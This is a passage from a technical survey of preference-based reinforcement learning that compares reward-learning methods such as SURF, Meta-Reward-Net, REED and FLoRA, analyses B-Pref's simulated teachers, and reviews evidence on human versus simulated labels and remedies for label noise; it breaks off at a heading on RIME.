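Park and colleagues noted that PEBBLE needed 2,500 queries to match SAC on Window Open, about six times SURF's 400. They took the 2,500 figure from the original PEBBLE experiments, in which Lee and colleagues used different settings.

| | PEBBLE, original experiments | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2,500 | 400 |
| Steps per clip | 10 | 60 |
| Labelled steps in total | 50,000 | 48,000 |
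| Queries per batch | 64 | 10 |
| Steps between batches | 2,400 | 5,000 |

The two methods therefore learned from almost the same amount of labelled behaviour. A person would probably still prefer to answer 400 queries, because understanding even a very short clip takes some time. But PEBBLE could use longer clips too. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, gave PEBBLE 25-step clips and more frequent batches of queries on robot-arm tasks, and found that both changes together improved it.

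The timing of the queries also differed. If Lee and colleagues used their usual robot-arm schedule for Window Open, PEBBLE's queries ended after about 94,000 steps, while SURF's continued until 200,000 and so covered more competent behaviour. The rule for choosing pairs is less likely to explain the difference in results, because both methods chose uncertain pairs and Lee and colleagues had found that the rule mattered little on this task.

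The direct comparison at 400 queries is better evidence, because there PEBBLE used 50-step clips and the same schedule as SURF. It shows that SURF got more out of 400 labels, though its clips were 20% longer. Measuring how many labels SURF saved would require giving PEBBLE more queries under the same settings until it matched SURF's performance.

### Meta-Reward-Net: using the critic to test the reward

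Also in 2022, Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net*, proposed judging the reward model partly by how well the critic learns from it. Because the critic estimates returns, it can also predict which of two clips the teacher will prefer. Meta-Reward-Net computes this prediction from the first state and action of each clip:

$$P_\theta[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_1, a^0_1)}{\exp Q_\theta(s^0_1, a^0_1) + \exp Q_\theta(s^1_1, a^1_1)}$$

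where $\theta$ are the critic's weights. Training then repeats four steps:

1. A copy of the critic takes one trial step of learning on transitions from the replay buffer, with rewards from the current reward model.
2. The method tests this copy on the labelled pairs and measures the cross-entropy loss of its predictions.
3. It adjusts the reward model so that the same trial step would have produced better predictions.
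4. The real critic learns from the adjusted rewards, and the policy learns from the critic.

In the third step, the method calculates how the critic's loss would change if the reward for each sampled transition were slightly higher or lower. If a higher reward for a transition would bring the critic's predictions closer to the teacher's labels, the method raises that reward. The reward model therefore learns from transitions that no teacher has labelled. It continues to train on the labelled pairs in the usual way, and Liu and colleagues argue that both kinds of training are necessary.

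However, the critic's prediction is a poor match for the teacher's comparison. The teacher compared what happened during the two clips, but the critic estimates the return from each clip's first step onwards, with no end point. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 50 steps account for only about 40% of the total weight. The critic also receives none of a clip's actions after the first. If two clips begin with the same state and action but the robot falls over in one of them, the critic must give both the same value, whatever the label.

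Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed PEBBLE and SURF when labels were few and learned a more accurate critic than PEBBLE. They also prove that training converges under certain conditions, though not necessarily to the right reward. Metcalf and colleagues raised the concern that the policy might bias the reward model by influencing how it learns. A reward that is easy for the critic to learn from is useful to the agent, but it isn't necessarily closer to what the teacher wants.

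### REED: learning what actions lead to

A reward model trained only on labels doesn't recognise that two different movements have the same result, so it may need separate labels for a robot that falls by leaning too far and one that falls by crossing its legs. In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) first train the network to predict the result of each action, a method they call REED. They expected this to help the reward model generalise between actions with similar outcomes.

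The network encodes each state and action as a short list of numbers. A small additional network learns to predict the next state's encoding from this one. This training needs no labels, so REED uses every transition in the replay buffer. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoding, and only this part depends on the teacher's answers. REED repeats the prediction training each time it updates the reward model, before it chooses the next queries.

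Metcalf and colleagues tested two ways of scoring the predictions. The distillation version rewards the network for a prediction that points in the same direction as the encoding of the true next state. The contrastive version also requires the prediction to be closer to the true next state than to other states, which prevents collapse, where the network succeeds trivially by giving every state the same encoding. The distillation version collapsed at every budget on both robot-arm tasks they tested, Button Press and Sweep Into.

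On Walker with 100 labels, PEBBLE's normalised return rose from 0.34 to 0.68 with distillation and 0.78 with the contrastive version. On Cheetah it rose from 0.40 to 0.69 with distillation and 0.64 with the contrastive version. Preference PPO gained much less from REED on these two tasks. In a later test with images, Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with an extra training task that did not involve predicting the next state, and concluded that the benefit came from learning the dynamics and not just from extra training.

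### SURF, Meta-Reward-Net and REED compared

In 2024 Metcalf and colleagues ran all three methods in the same experiments as PEBBLE. The normalised returns are again averages over all of training. The REED column shows the contrastive version.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | Meta-Reward-Net | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
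| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

SURF's advantage with 50 labels and its much smaller gain on Walker with 500 both agree with its original results. But on Cheetah, SURF hardly improved between 50 and 500 labels and ended up 0.30 below PEBBLE. That difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Confident but wrong pseudo-labels could cause this by counteracting the additional correct labels. But RUNE, which uses no pseudo-labels, also did worse than PEBBLE on Cheetah, at 0.61, so the cause may be the settings or the code.

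REED had the best results on Walker and Cheetah. The 2024 paper claims that REED with 50 labels performed as well as existing methods with 500 on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, but the table doesn't support this for Walker or Cheetah. On Walker, the better version of REED reached 0.66 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE reached 0.74 with 500. On Cheetah, the figures were 0.70 and 0.86.

The table above leaves out Quadruped because some of the published figures appear to be copying errors. With 500 labels, the 2024 paper reports the same means and standard deviations for SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net that the 2022 paper reported for three versions of Preference PPO. With 50 labels, it reports a score of 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net, which is the score the 2022 paper reported for REED.

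### Few-shot preference learning: practising on other tasks

Opening a door and opening a drawer both require the arm to reach for a handle and pull it. Hejna and Sadigh therefore trained a reward model on ten robot-arm tasks and then adapted it to a new one with a small number of queries. They used MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of the practice tasks in a few steps:

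$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\, \nabla_\psi \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\, \mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

The expression in the inner brackets gives the weights $\psi$ after one learning step on the labels $\mathcal{D}_i$ of task $i$. MAML measures the loss after that step and changes the starting weights to reduce it. On the new task, the reward model returns to these starting weights after each batch of queries and adapts again to all the labels collected so far. This worked better than continuing to train from the previous weights.

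Agents trained with the adapted reward models had success rates close to 100% on almost all of six new tasks, using a twentieth of the largest label budget that Lee and colleagues used for each task. PEBBLE learned little with so few labels. Halving this smaller budget made almost no difference on three of the tasks.

The factor of 20 counts only the queries about the new task. For pretraining, Hejna and Sadigh used 25 variations of each of the ten tasks and 6,000 labelled pairs per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. A program produced these labels from the true rewards, and much of the behaviour came from scripted experts. The method therefore saves labels only for someone who already has data on many related tasks.

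The new task also has to resemble the old ones. In a test with Cheetah, the reward model learned to reward running at 1.5 metres per second after about 100 queries, while PEBBLE was still far from doing so after 1,000. But the practice tasks had included speeds of 1.25 and 1.75, so the new task differed little from them.

An experienced user also trained agents by answering queries. Pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to people, so Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip difficult ones and chose more of the pairs at random. The user taught the arm to close a window, which it failed to learn with PEBBLE. Pretraining on earlier tasks helped less with closing a door. The arm can close a door by slamming into it, but the pretrained reward model rewarded it for grasping the handle first. Pretraining on old tasks can therefore introduce errors into the reward for a new one.

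### FLoRA: adjusting a reward that already works

Sometimes a user wants a robot to do a task it already knows in a different way. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) give the example of an arm that can close a drawer and should now close it from the right. When they retrained the whole reward model on 200 new labels, it gave high rewards only to a narrow range of movements on the right. The arm learned to avoid the left side but might push against the table instead of the drawer. They call this failure catastrophic reward forgetting.

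FLoRA leaves the original weights $\psi_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction to each hidden layer:

$$\psi = \psi_0 + \psi_B\,\psi_A$$

For a layer that connects 256 units to 256 others, $\psi_0$ contains 65,536 numbers. The researchers used a $\psi_B$ with 256 rows and 16 columns and a $\psi_A$ with 16 rows and 256 columns, so FLoRA trains only 8,192 numbers. Since $\psi_B$ starts at zero, the reward is initially unchanged. This technique, called low-rank adaptation, is common in language models.

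Marta and colleagues used a simulated teacher that answered about 10% of queries wrongly. They measured each agent's return on the original task and on the new style. For the walking and running robots, the new style was to hold the body or head high. For the others, it was to keep the arm off the left side. Each result is the mean of five runs.

| Task | New labels | Return measured | FLoRA | SURF | Retraining all weights |
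|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 200 | Original task | 1,044 | 738 | 210 |
| Button Press | 200 | New style | −13 | −21 | −22 |
| Cheetah | 20 | Original task | 429 | 226 | 210 |
| Cheetah | 20 | New style | −92 | −49 | −56 |
| Walker | 50 | Original task | 482 | 577 | 328 |
| Walker | 50 | New style | 633 | 775 | 722 |

FLoRA preserved performance on the original task better than full retraining in all three cases, but it adopted the new style less well on Cheetah and Walker. On Walker, SURF did better than FLoRA on both measures. Combining FLoRA and SURF gave a higher original-task return than either method alone in all three cases, reaching 721 on Walker.

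They also measured the EPIC distance between the original reward for closing the drawer and each adapted reward, which was 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.257 for SURF and 0.327 for full retraining. A smaller distance means that the model has kept more of the old reward. It doesn't show how accurately the model has learned the new preference, because a model that ignored the new labels would have the smallest distance.

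On a real four-legged robot trained in simulation to follow a person, FLoRA reached the goal in 65% of 20 trials and needed the robot's built-in collision avoidance in 10%. SURF reached the goal in 75% of trials but needed collision avoidance in 40%. Each method used 100 new labels. The original reward models had already required between 500 labels, for the simulated walking and running tasks, and 20,000, for Button Press. FLoRA therefore reduces the number of labels needed to change a learned reward, but not the number needed to learn it in the first place.

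## Simulated teachers that are myopic, noisy or inconsistent

Most of the experiments described so far used a perfect simulated teacher. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues wrote a simulated teacher that can also be myopic, noisy, careless or undecided.

### The teacher program

The program receives two clips and works through up to four steps:

1. It adds up the true reward in each clip. If both totals fall below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the query.
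2. If the totals differ by less than another threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it labels the clips equally good.
3. Otherwise it chooses between the clips at random, with the probability given by the formula below.
4. It reverses that choice with probability $\epsilon$.

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}$$

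This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward instead of the learned one, and with two extra parameters. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ it tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect teacher. The discount $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted. At 0.9, the last step of the clip counts in full, the step before it counts 90% and the one before that 81%, as if the teacher remembered the end of the clip best. (This discount belongs to the teacher and is separate from the agent's discount factor.)

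Lee and colleagues defined six teachers. Oracle is the perfect teacher, and each of the other five changes one parameter.

We can compare them on two invented 50-step clips. In clip A, a robot walks at a moderate pace for 40 steps, earning 0.5 per step, then falls and earns nothing for the last 10. In clip B, it shuffles for 40 steps, earning 0.2 per step, then strides for the last 10, earning 0.9 per step. The totals are 20 for A and 17 for B. At this point in training, the agent's average return is 800 over a 1,000-step episode.

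| Teacher | Change from Oracle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stoc (stochastic) | $\beta = 1$ | A with probability 0.95 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | A with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | A |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Equally good |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | B |

Stoc's probability comes from the gap of 3 between the totals, since $1/(1+e^{-3})$ is about 0.95. Mistake first picks A, as Oracle does, and then reverses one answer in ten. (The appendix to *B-Pref* lists Mistake with an error probability of 0, which would make it identical to Oracle and is presumably a misprint.)

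The myopic teacher prefers B because the last 10 steps carry about 65% of the total weight in a 50-step clip. Its weighted totals are about 6.5 for B and 1.7 for A. A discount of 0.9 is a severe handicap on long clips but a fairly mild one on very short ones. The first step has a weight of 0.006 in the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for Walker and Quadruped, and 0.08 in the 25-step clips they used for the robot arm. In the 10-step clips of the original *PEBBLE* arm experiments, it would have been 0.39.

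### Thresholds that rise with the agent

Skip and Equal need thresholds that suit tasks with very different rewards. Lee and colleagues tied both to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \cdot \frac{H}{T}\, R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the clip, $T$ the length of the episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the current policy's average return, so the threshold is a tenth of what the agent earns in an average clip. In the example it is 0.1 × 50/1,000 × 800, or 4. The totals of 20 and 17 differ by less than 4, so Equal labels the clips a tie. Skip discards a query only if both totals are below the threshold, so it keeps this one and picks A.

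The same pair can get a different answer earlier in training. When the agent's average return was 500, the threshold was 2.5, so Equal would have preferred A.

This rule also makes Skip behave unlike a person at the start of training. A person would probably decline to compare the two clips of a twitching robot from the *PEBBLE* example, with totals of 1.2 and 1.3. But if the agent's average return is only 30, the threshold is 0.15, so Skip picks the second clip. It would discard the pair only much later, once the agent walked well and the clips were still in the replay buffer. So in practice, Skip mostly removes comparisons between two outdated clips. A discarded pair still uses up a query, because each batch has a fixed number of queries.

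### Stoc depends on the scale of the reward

With $\beta$ fixed at 1, Stoc's reliability depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward in the walking task is multiplied by ten, the best policy stays the same, but the gap between clips A and B grows from 3 to 30, and Stoc almost never picks B. If every reward is instead divided by ten, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and Stoc picks A only 57% of the time.

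Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the randomness of this formula, so they fitted a scaling factor before comparing models of human choice.

Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between B-Pref's two collections of tasks. A 50-step clip on Walker can earn up to 50, and a 25-step clip in Meta-World up to 250. When two clips' totals differ by 1% of the maximum, Stoc picks the worse clip 38% of the time on Walker, where the gap is 0.5, and 8% of the time in Meta-World, where the gap is 2.5. An agent that copes better with Stoc on Button Press than on Walker may therefore have done so only because its teacher was more reliable.

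### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Stoc and Mistake make random errors, so showing them the same pair five times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of a wrong result. The chance drops from 10% to 0.9% for Mistake and, for our pair, from 5% to 0.1% for Stoc. Repetition doesn't help with Myopic, which would answer B all five times.

Researchers rarely repeat a query, but the reward model in effect averages out label errors across pairs that show the same behaviour. If one label ranks sliding above walking and nine rank walking higher, the nine largely decide what the model learns. This averaging requires several labels for each behaviour. With a budget of 50 labels, the Mistake teacher gives about five wrong ones, and a rare behaviour such as sliding might appear in only one labelled pair. The model's only evidence about sliding would then have a one in ten chance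 of being wrong.

Mistake and Stoc also make their errors on different pairs. Stoc is wrong mainly when two clips are almost equally good, which does the agent little harm. Mistake reverses an obvious comparison, such as walking versus falling, as often as a close one, and each obvious error has a large effect on the network's training. The same 10% error rate therefore affects training differently for each teacher.

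Random errors even help in one respect. Knox and colleagues proved that a perfect teacher who compares total rewards can leave the best policy undetermined, no matter how many labels it gives. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some reward and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. But Oracle prefers a win to safety and safety to a loss whether the win is 9 or 11, so its labels can't be used to tell which action is better.

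A noisy teacher's answers do contain this information, because how often the teacher errs depends on the size of the gap. If we divide all these rewards by ten, Stoc prefers a win of 1.1 to safety 75% of the time and a win of 0.9 only 71% of the time. But measuring that difference would take far more labels than are available to methods in this field. With so few labels, the damage from random errors is likely to matter more than this information.

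#### Systematic errors

A systematic error doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. Suppose a person watching short videos mistakes a robot sliding on its chest for one crawling fast, and always prefers this to walking. A reward model trained on two hundred such labels will give the wrong ranking a higher probability than one trained on twenty. The agent is also likely to exploit this error.

Myopic answers any one pair systematically, but its effect on the reward model is less clear. The model scores each step without information about its position in the clip, and clips start at random points. A stumble that Myopic gives little weight at the start of one clip may determine its answer when it comes at the end of another. If the robot moves steadily and earns the same reward at every step within each clip, Myopic and Oracle give the same answer.

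So part of the bias may average out over many different clips, but not over repeated views of one clip. The start of an episode is an exception because its first step can only be the first step of a clip, where its weight is 0.006. A myopic teacher's labels therefore give almost no information about how the robot should start moving.

In B-Pref, the learning algorithm receives no information about which fault its teacher has. The reward model always uses the plain Bradley–Terry formula, which describes the Stoc teacher but none of the others. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that this mismatch could lead to poor inference.

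*Human irrationality* (2021) measured the effect of such an assumption in a related problem, where a program infers a person's reward from their actions instead of from comparisons. Always assuming that the person was merely noisy harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one lies beyond their planning horizon. A program that treats the person as noisy infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

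Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, used small biases chosen to do the most harm to show that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so a more accurate model of the teacher guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

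### Do people answer like these teachers?

All six teachers start from the benchmark's own reward. People may disagree with that reward even when they pay close attention and make no mistakes.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled pairs of three-second clips themselves and compared their labels with those of a perfect simulated teacher. The rate of disagreement was high on all their tasks. In one pair, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The simulated teacher chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although it had flipped onto its back, and the person chose the clip in which it was still upright. In another pair, the simulated teacher's label did not take into account that a two-legged robot was falling over.

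Some of the measured disagreement between people and programs comes from giving them different criteria, and neither disagreement here looks like noise. The researchers had written instructions to rank a robot lower if it was lying on its back, hovering or heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to it. The benchmark's reward has no such rule. Different instructions probably also explain why people outperformed the program on Ant in 2017.

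Kim and colleagues then trained reward models on both sets of labels. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting during training. They tested a standard reward model and their own, also called Preference Transformer, which takes earlier steps into account and learns how much weight to give each step. The scores below are averages over four data sets and eight runs. For the maze, walking and hopping tasks, 100 is the score of an expert agent. For the robot arm, the score is the success rate in per cent.

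| Task | Reward model | Simulated teacher | Human labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Standard | 26 | 20 | 59 |
| Maze | Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 | 59 |
| Walking and hopping | Standard | 80 | 62 | 84 |
| Walking and hopping | Preference Transformer | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Standard | 77 | 73 | 79 |
| Robot arm | Preference Transformer | 78 | 75 | 79 |

The standard model did worse with human labels than with simulated ones on all three groups of tasks, while Preference Transformer did about equally well with both. This suggests that human answers depend on how a clip unfolds in ways that a sum over separate steps can't capture. The largest drop is weak evidence, though, because most of it comes from one hopping data set, where the standard model's score fell from 63 to 12 with a standard deviation of 30.

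The weights that Preference Transformer learned also give a hint about whether people are short-sighted. In the clips that Kim and colleagues plotted, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. B-Pref's Myopic teacher weights each step only by how close it is to the end of the clip. If the plotted clips are typical, people respond to striking events wherever they occur, which Myopic's discount can't reproduce.

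The researchers also used 300 human queries to teach a one-legged robot to do double backflips, which an agent with a standard reward model failed to learn. Judging a double backflip requires counting rotations, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect that count.

#### Crowd workers

People who design learning algorithms may not be typical teachers. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid workers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker received written criteria and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. They also mixed in some pairs with known expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

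They tested this procedure on a simulated driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. The examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the workers' labels reached 98% agreement with those of expert annotators. This figure measures agreement between people, not agreement with a simulated teacher, and it doesn't show that unfiltered labels would be as reliable.

With 2,000 labelled pairs per Atari game, agents trained on the workers' labels had higher average scores in all five games than agents trained on a simulated teacher's labels. The differences were tiny in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, but clear in Breakout (34 versus 3) and Qbert (11,300 versus about 8,200). Breakout may favour people because its score changes only when the ball hits a brick. Two short clips without a hit have the same total score, but a person can see which player is about to miss the ball.

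On the driving tasks, agents trained on human labels succeeded more often at turning left (70% against 52%) and cruising (62% against 55%), and about equally often when other cars cut in. Each average comes from only three runs.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that simulated labels, though free of noise, are short-sighted and lack a person's overall view. Their results on walking and hopping robots are more mixed. With the offline algorithm TD3BC and a standard reward model, the average score was 75 with simulated labels and 52 with human labels. With TD3BC and a transformer reward model, the scores were 63 with simulated labels and 72 with human labels. With the algorithm IQL and the standard model, the score was about 73 with either kind of label.

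*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also found that the effect of using simulated labels instead of human ones depends on the algorithm. One baseline did much worse with simulated labels, while the paper's own method and another baseline performed about the same with both. The paper recommends against treating the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

So there is no fixed ratio for converting between human and simulated labels. A method's rank with a simulated teacher may change when people answer the queries, and researchers can't predict from these studies whether it will rise or fall.

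### Judging by regret

Yuan and colleagues call simulated teachers short-sighted because even a perfect one does not account for what is likely to happen after a clip ends. B-Pref's Myopic teacher is short-sighted in a different sense, in that it gives less weight to the beginning of the clip.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people do take this into account. Under their model, people compare how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return an agent could still earn from state $s$. In an environment without chance events, the regret of a clip is

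$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

The bracketed expression is the reward the agent earned during the clip plus the most it can still earn afterwards. If the agent acted perfectly, this sum equals $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ and the regret is zero. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same kind of formula as before, with negative regret in place of reward.

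In the simplest example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so a teacher who compares totals has no preference. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Under the regret model, the teacher has a 98% chance of preferring the clip that moves towards the goal.

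The regret model can also explain a preference for clip B in the earlier example. Suppose both clips start from equally good states. At the end of A the robot is lying on the ground, and getting up takes 20 steps in which a good walker would have earned about 1 per step. At the end of B it is already striding. B's expected future reward is therefore about 20 higher, which outweighs A's lead of 3, so B has less regret.

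Myopic also prefers B, so you can't tell from a single label whether the person forgot the start of the clip or considered what would come next. Other pairs can distinguish the two explanations. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher total reward because it has not hit anything yet. Oracle therefore prefers it, and Myopic would too if the scrape were the only penalty, but the regret model prefers the car that escaped.

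#### Evidence from a delivery game

To test the model on people, Knox and colleagues used a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount for each move. Participants recruited online learned the rules, played several rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

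Each model was tested on answers that had not been used to fit it, with the same cross-entropy loss that trains reward models. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The model based on total reward had a loss of 0.62, and the regret model had a loss of 0.57. The regret model describes the answers better, but neither model is precise. Their losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 57% for the answer the person gave, although answers of "same" limit how well any such model can do.

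The choice of model mattered most when labels were few. The researchers split the preferences into groups and learned a reward from each group. With roughly 180 or more preferences per group, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour. With about 18 to 90, the regret model led to it more often than the other model.

This is good evidence, but only about one small game. The participants knew the reward exactly because the researchers had explained it in dollars, and the van's movements involved no chance. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is harder when judging a robot's joint movements. Computing $V^*$ is easy on a small grid but requires an approximation on larger tasks.

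#### What the reward model learns from such labels

If people do judge by regret, a standard reward model trained on their answers learns approximately the optimal advantage instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. An action's optimal advantage is the difference in expected return between taking it and taking the best action. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, and its sum over a clip is the negative of the regret.

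Using the advantage as a reward need not mislead the agent. In an environment without chance events, it equals

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is now the agent's discount factor. This is the true reward plus potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential, and shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

The two main measures of reward model error would give opposite results here. The EPIC distance from the true reward would be zero, because EPIC ignores shaping, but preference accuracy measured against Oracle would show many errors, including one on clips A and B. A reward model trained on human labels can therefore look inaccurate when measured against Oracle and still train the right behaviour. This holds at least if the model has learned the advantage exactly, which it will not have done from a few hundred labels.

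### Combining the faults

Lee and colleagues anticipated the objection that no real person is like any one of their teachers. They changed one parameter at a time to isolate the effect of each fault, and noted that other researchers could easily combine several faults in one teacher.

Isolating faults is a sound way to find out why an algorithm fails. Combining them requires more than setting two parameters, because making a noisy teacher myopic also makes it noisier. Suppose two robots move steadily and their clips have total rewards of 20 and 17, so that Stoc picks the better clip 95% of the time. If we also make Stoc myopic, the weights over 50 steps add up to about 10 instead of 50. The gap then shrinks from 3 to 0.6, and the teacher picks the better clip only 65% of the time. To add myopia without adding noise, a researcher would have to raise $\beta$ about fivefold.

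The program checks for ties before it applies the discount, so a teacher that was both Equal and Myopic would call clips A and B equally good, and its short-sightedness would not affect the label.

Combining the simulated teacher's parameter settings can't reproduce the disagreements that Kim and colleagues and Knox and colleagues found, because every setting uses the true reward of the steps inside the clip. If that reward ignores whether the robot is on its back, changing the parameters can make the teacher choose the upright robot by accident, but never because it is upright. Simulating a teacher that chooses the robot for being upright would require using a different reward for the labels than for the final score, or giving the teacher access to $V^*$.

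## Learning from wrong labels: results and remedies

For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and Preference PPO with all six teachers on Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into. PEBBLE's budget was 500 to 2,000 queries for the walking robots and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm. They published the scores, each the interquartile mean of ten runs, as charts without numbers. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes prefer the worse clip.

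On Quadruped, Skip and Equal even outperformed Oracle. When two clips have total rewards of 20.0 and 20.1, Oracle still labels one as better, and training pushes the predicted totals apart just as it would if one clip showed a walk and the other a fall. Equal labels such a pair a tie, so training pulls the predicted totals together. The queries Skip discards still count towards the budget, so it beat Oracle with fewer labels. Labels on outdated clips may therefore do some harm as well as waste queries.

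*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for PEBBLE with four of the teachers. The table shows average returns for the walking robots and success rates for the arm, over five runs.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

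The Quadruped results agree with those in *B-Pref*, but five runs would be weak evidence on their own because the standard deviation with Oracle was 194.

Lee and colleagues plotted the results for Myopic but did not discuss them. In the table, Myopic lowered the return only on Walker, and that drop could be chance, since the standard deviation was 166. Myopic did little measurable damage, probably because it agrees with Oracle whenever the robots move steadily.

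### Why small data sets suffer most

Suppose Mistake reverses 10% of its answers and the reward model receives an unlimited number of labels comparing walking with sliding. If $P$ is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers walking, the average loss is

$$-0.9 \log P - 0.1 \log(1-P)$$

This loss is smallest at $P = 0.9$, where the gap between the two total rewards is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2. With perfect labels, the loss would keep shrinking as the gap grew. The errors therefore limit the gap, but walking still ranks first. Even if 40% of the labels were wrong, the gap that minimises the loss would be about 0.4 in favour of walking.

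With only 500 labels, the errors are less likely to average out. Each reward network has more than 100,000 weights, so it can memorise all 500 labels, including about 50 wrong ones. If it learns a wrong label with 99% confidence, the gap for that pair becomes 4.6 in the wrong direction, and its predictions for similar clips may also be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues' results for PEBBLE on Walker fit this explanation. With 500 labels, its return was 749 when 10% of the labels were wrong, 490 at 20% and 230 at 30%. With 1,000 labels, it was 656 at 20% and 431 at 30%. But doubling the labels hardly helped on Quadruped or Button Press. With 20% of the labels wrong, the return on Quadruped rose from 171 to 212, and the success rate on Button Press rose from 22% to 26%.

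### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a standard remedy from image classification. It replaces each label $y$ with $0.9y + 0.05$, so (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05). The loss is then smallest at a predicted probability of 0.95, so training does not push the gap between the two segments' predicted returns beyond $\ln 19$, or about 2.9.

Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing with PEBBLE on Walker, using 500 queries and the Mistake teacher, and found only marginal gains. Cheng and colleagues tested it with 30% of the labels wrong. With smoothing, the return fell from 431 to 425 on Walker and from 125 to 117 on Quadruped. Success rose from 22% to 28% on Button Press but fell from 9% to 4% on Hammer.

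This is probably because smoothing treats right and wrong labels alike. Suppose the model correctly gives walking a 99% chance of beating sliding, and a wrong label favours sliding. The slope of the loss is 0.99 without smoothing and 0.94 with it, so the label still pushes the totals in the wrong direction almost as strongly.

Lee and colleagues based their smoothing on earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, which adjusted the prediction instead of the label. If the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, a predicted probability of $P$ becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, so no answer ever has a probability below 5%. In the same example, the slope is then only 0.15. This adjustment protects a ranking the model has already learned with confidence, but it can't help the model find the right ranking.

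### RIME: filtering and reversing suspect labels

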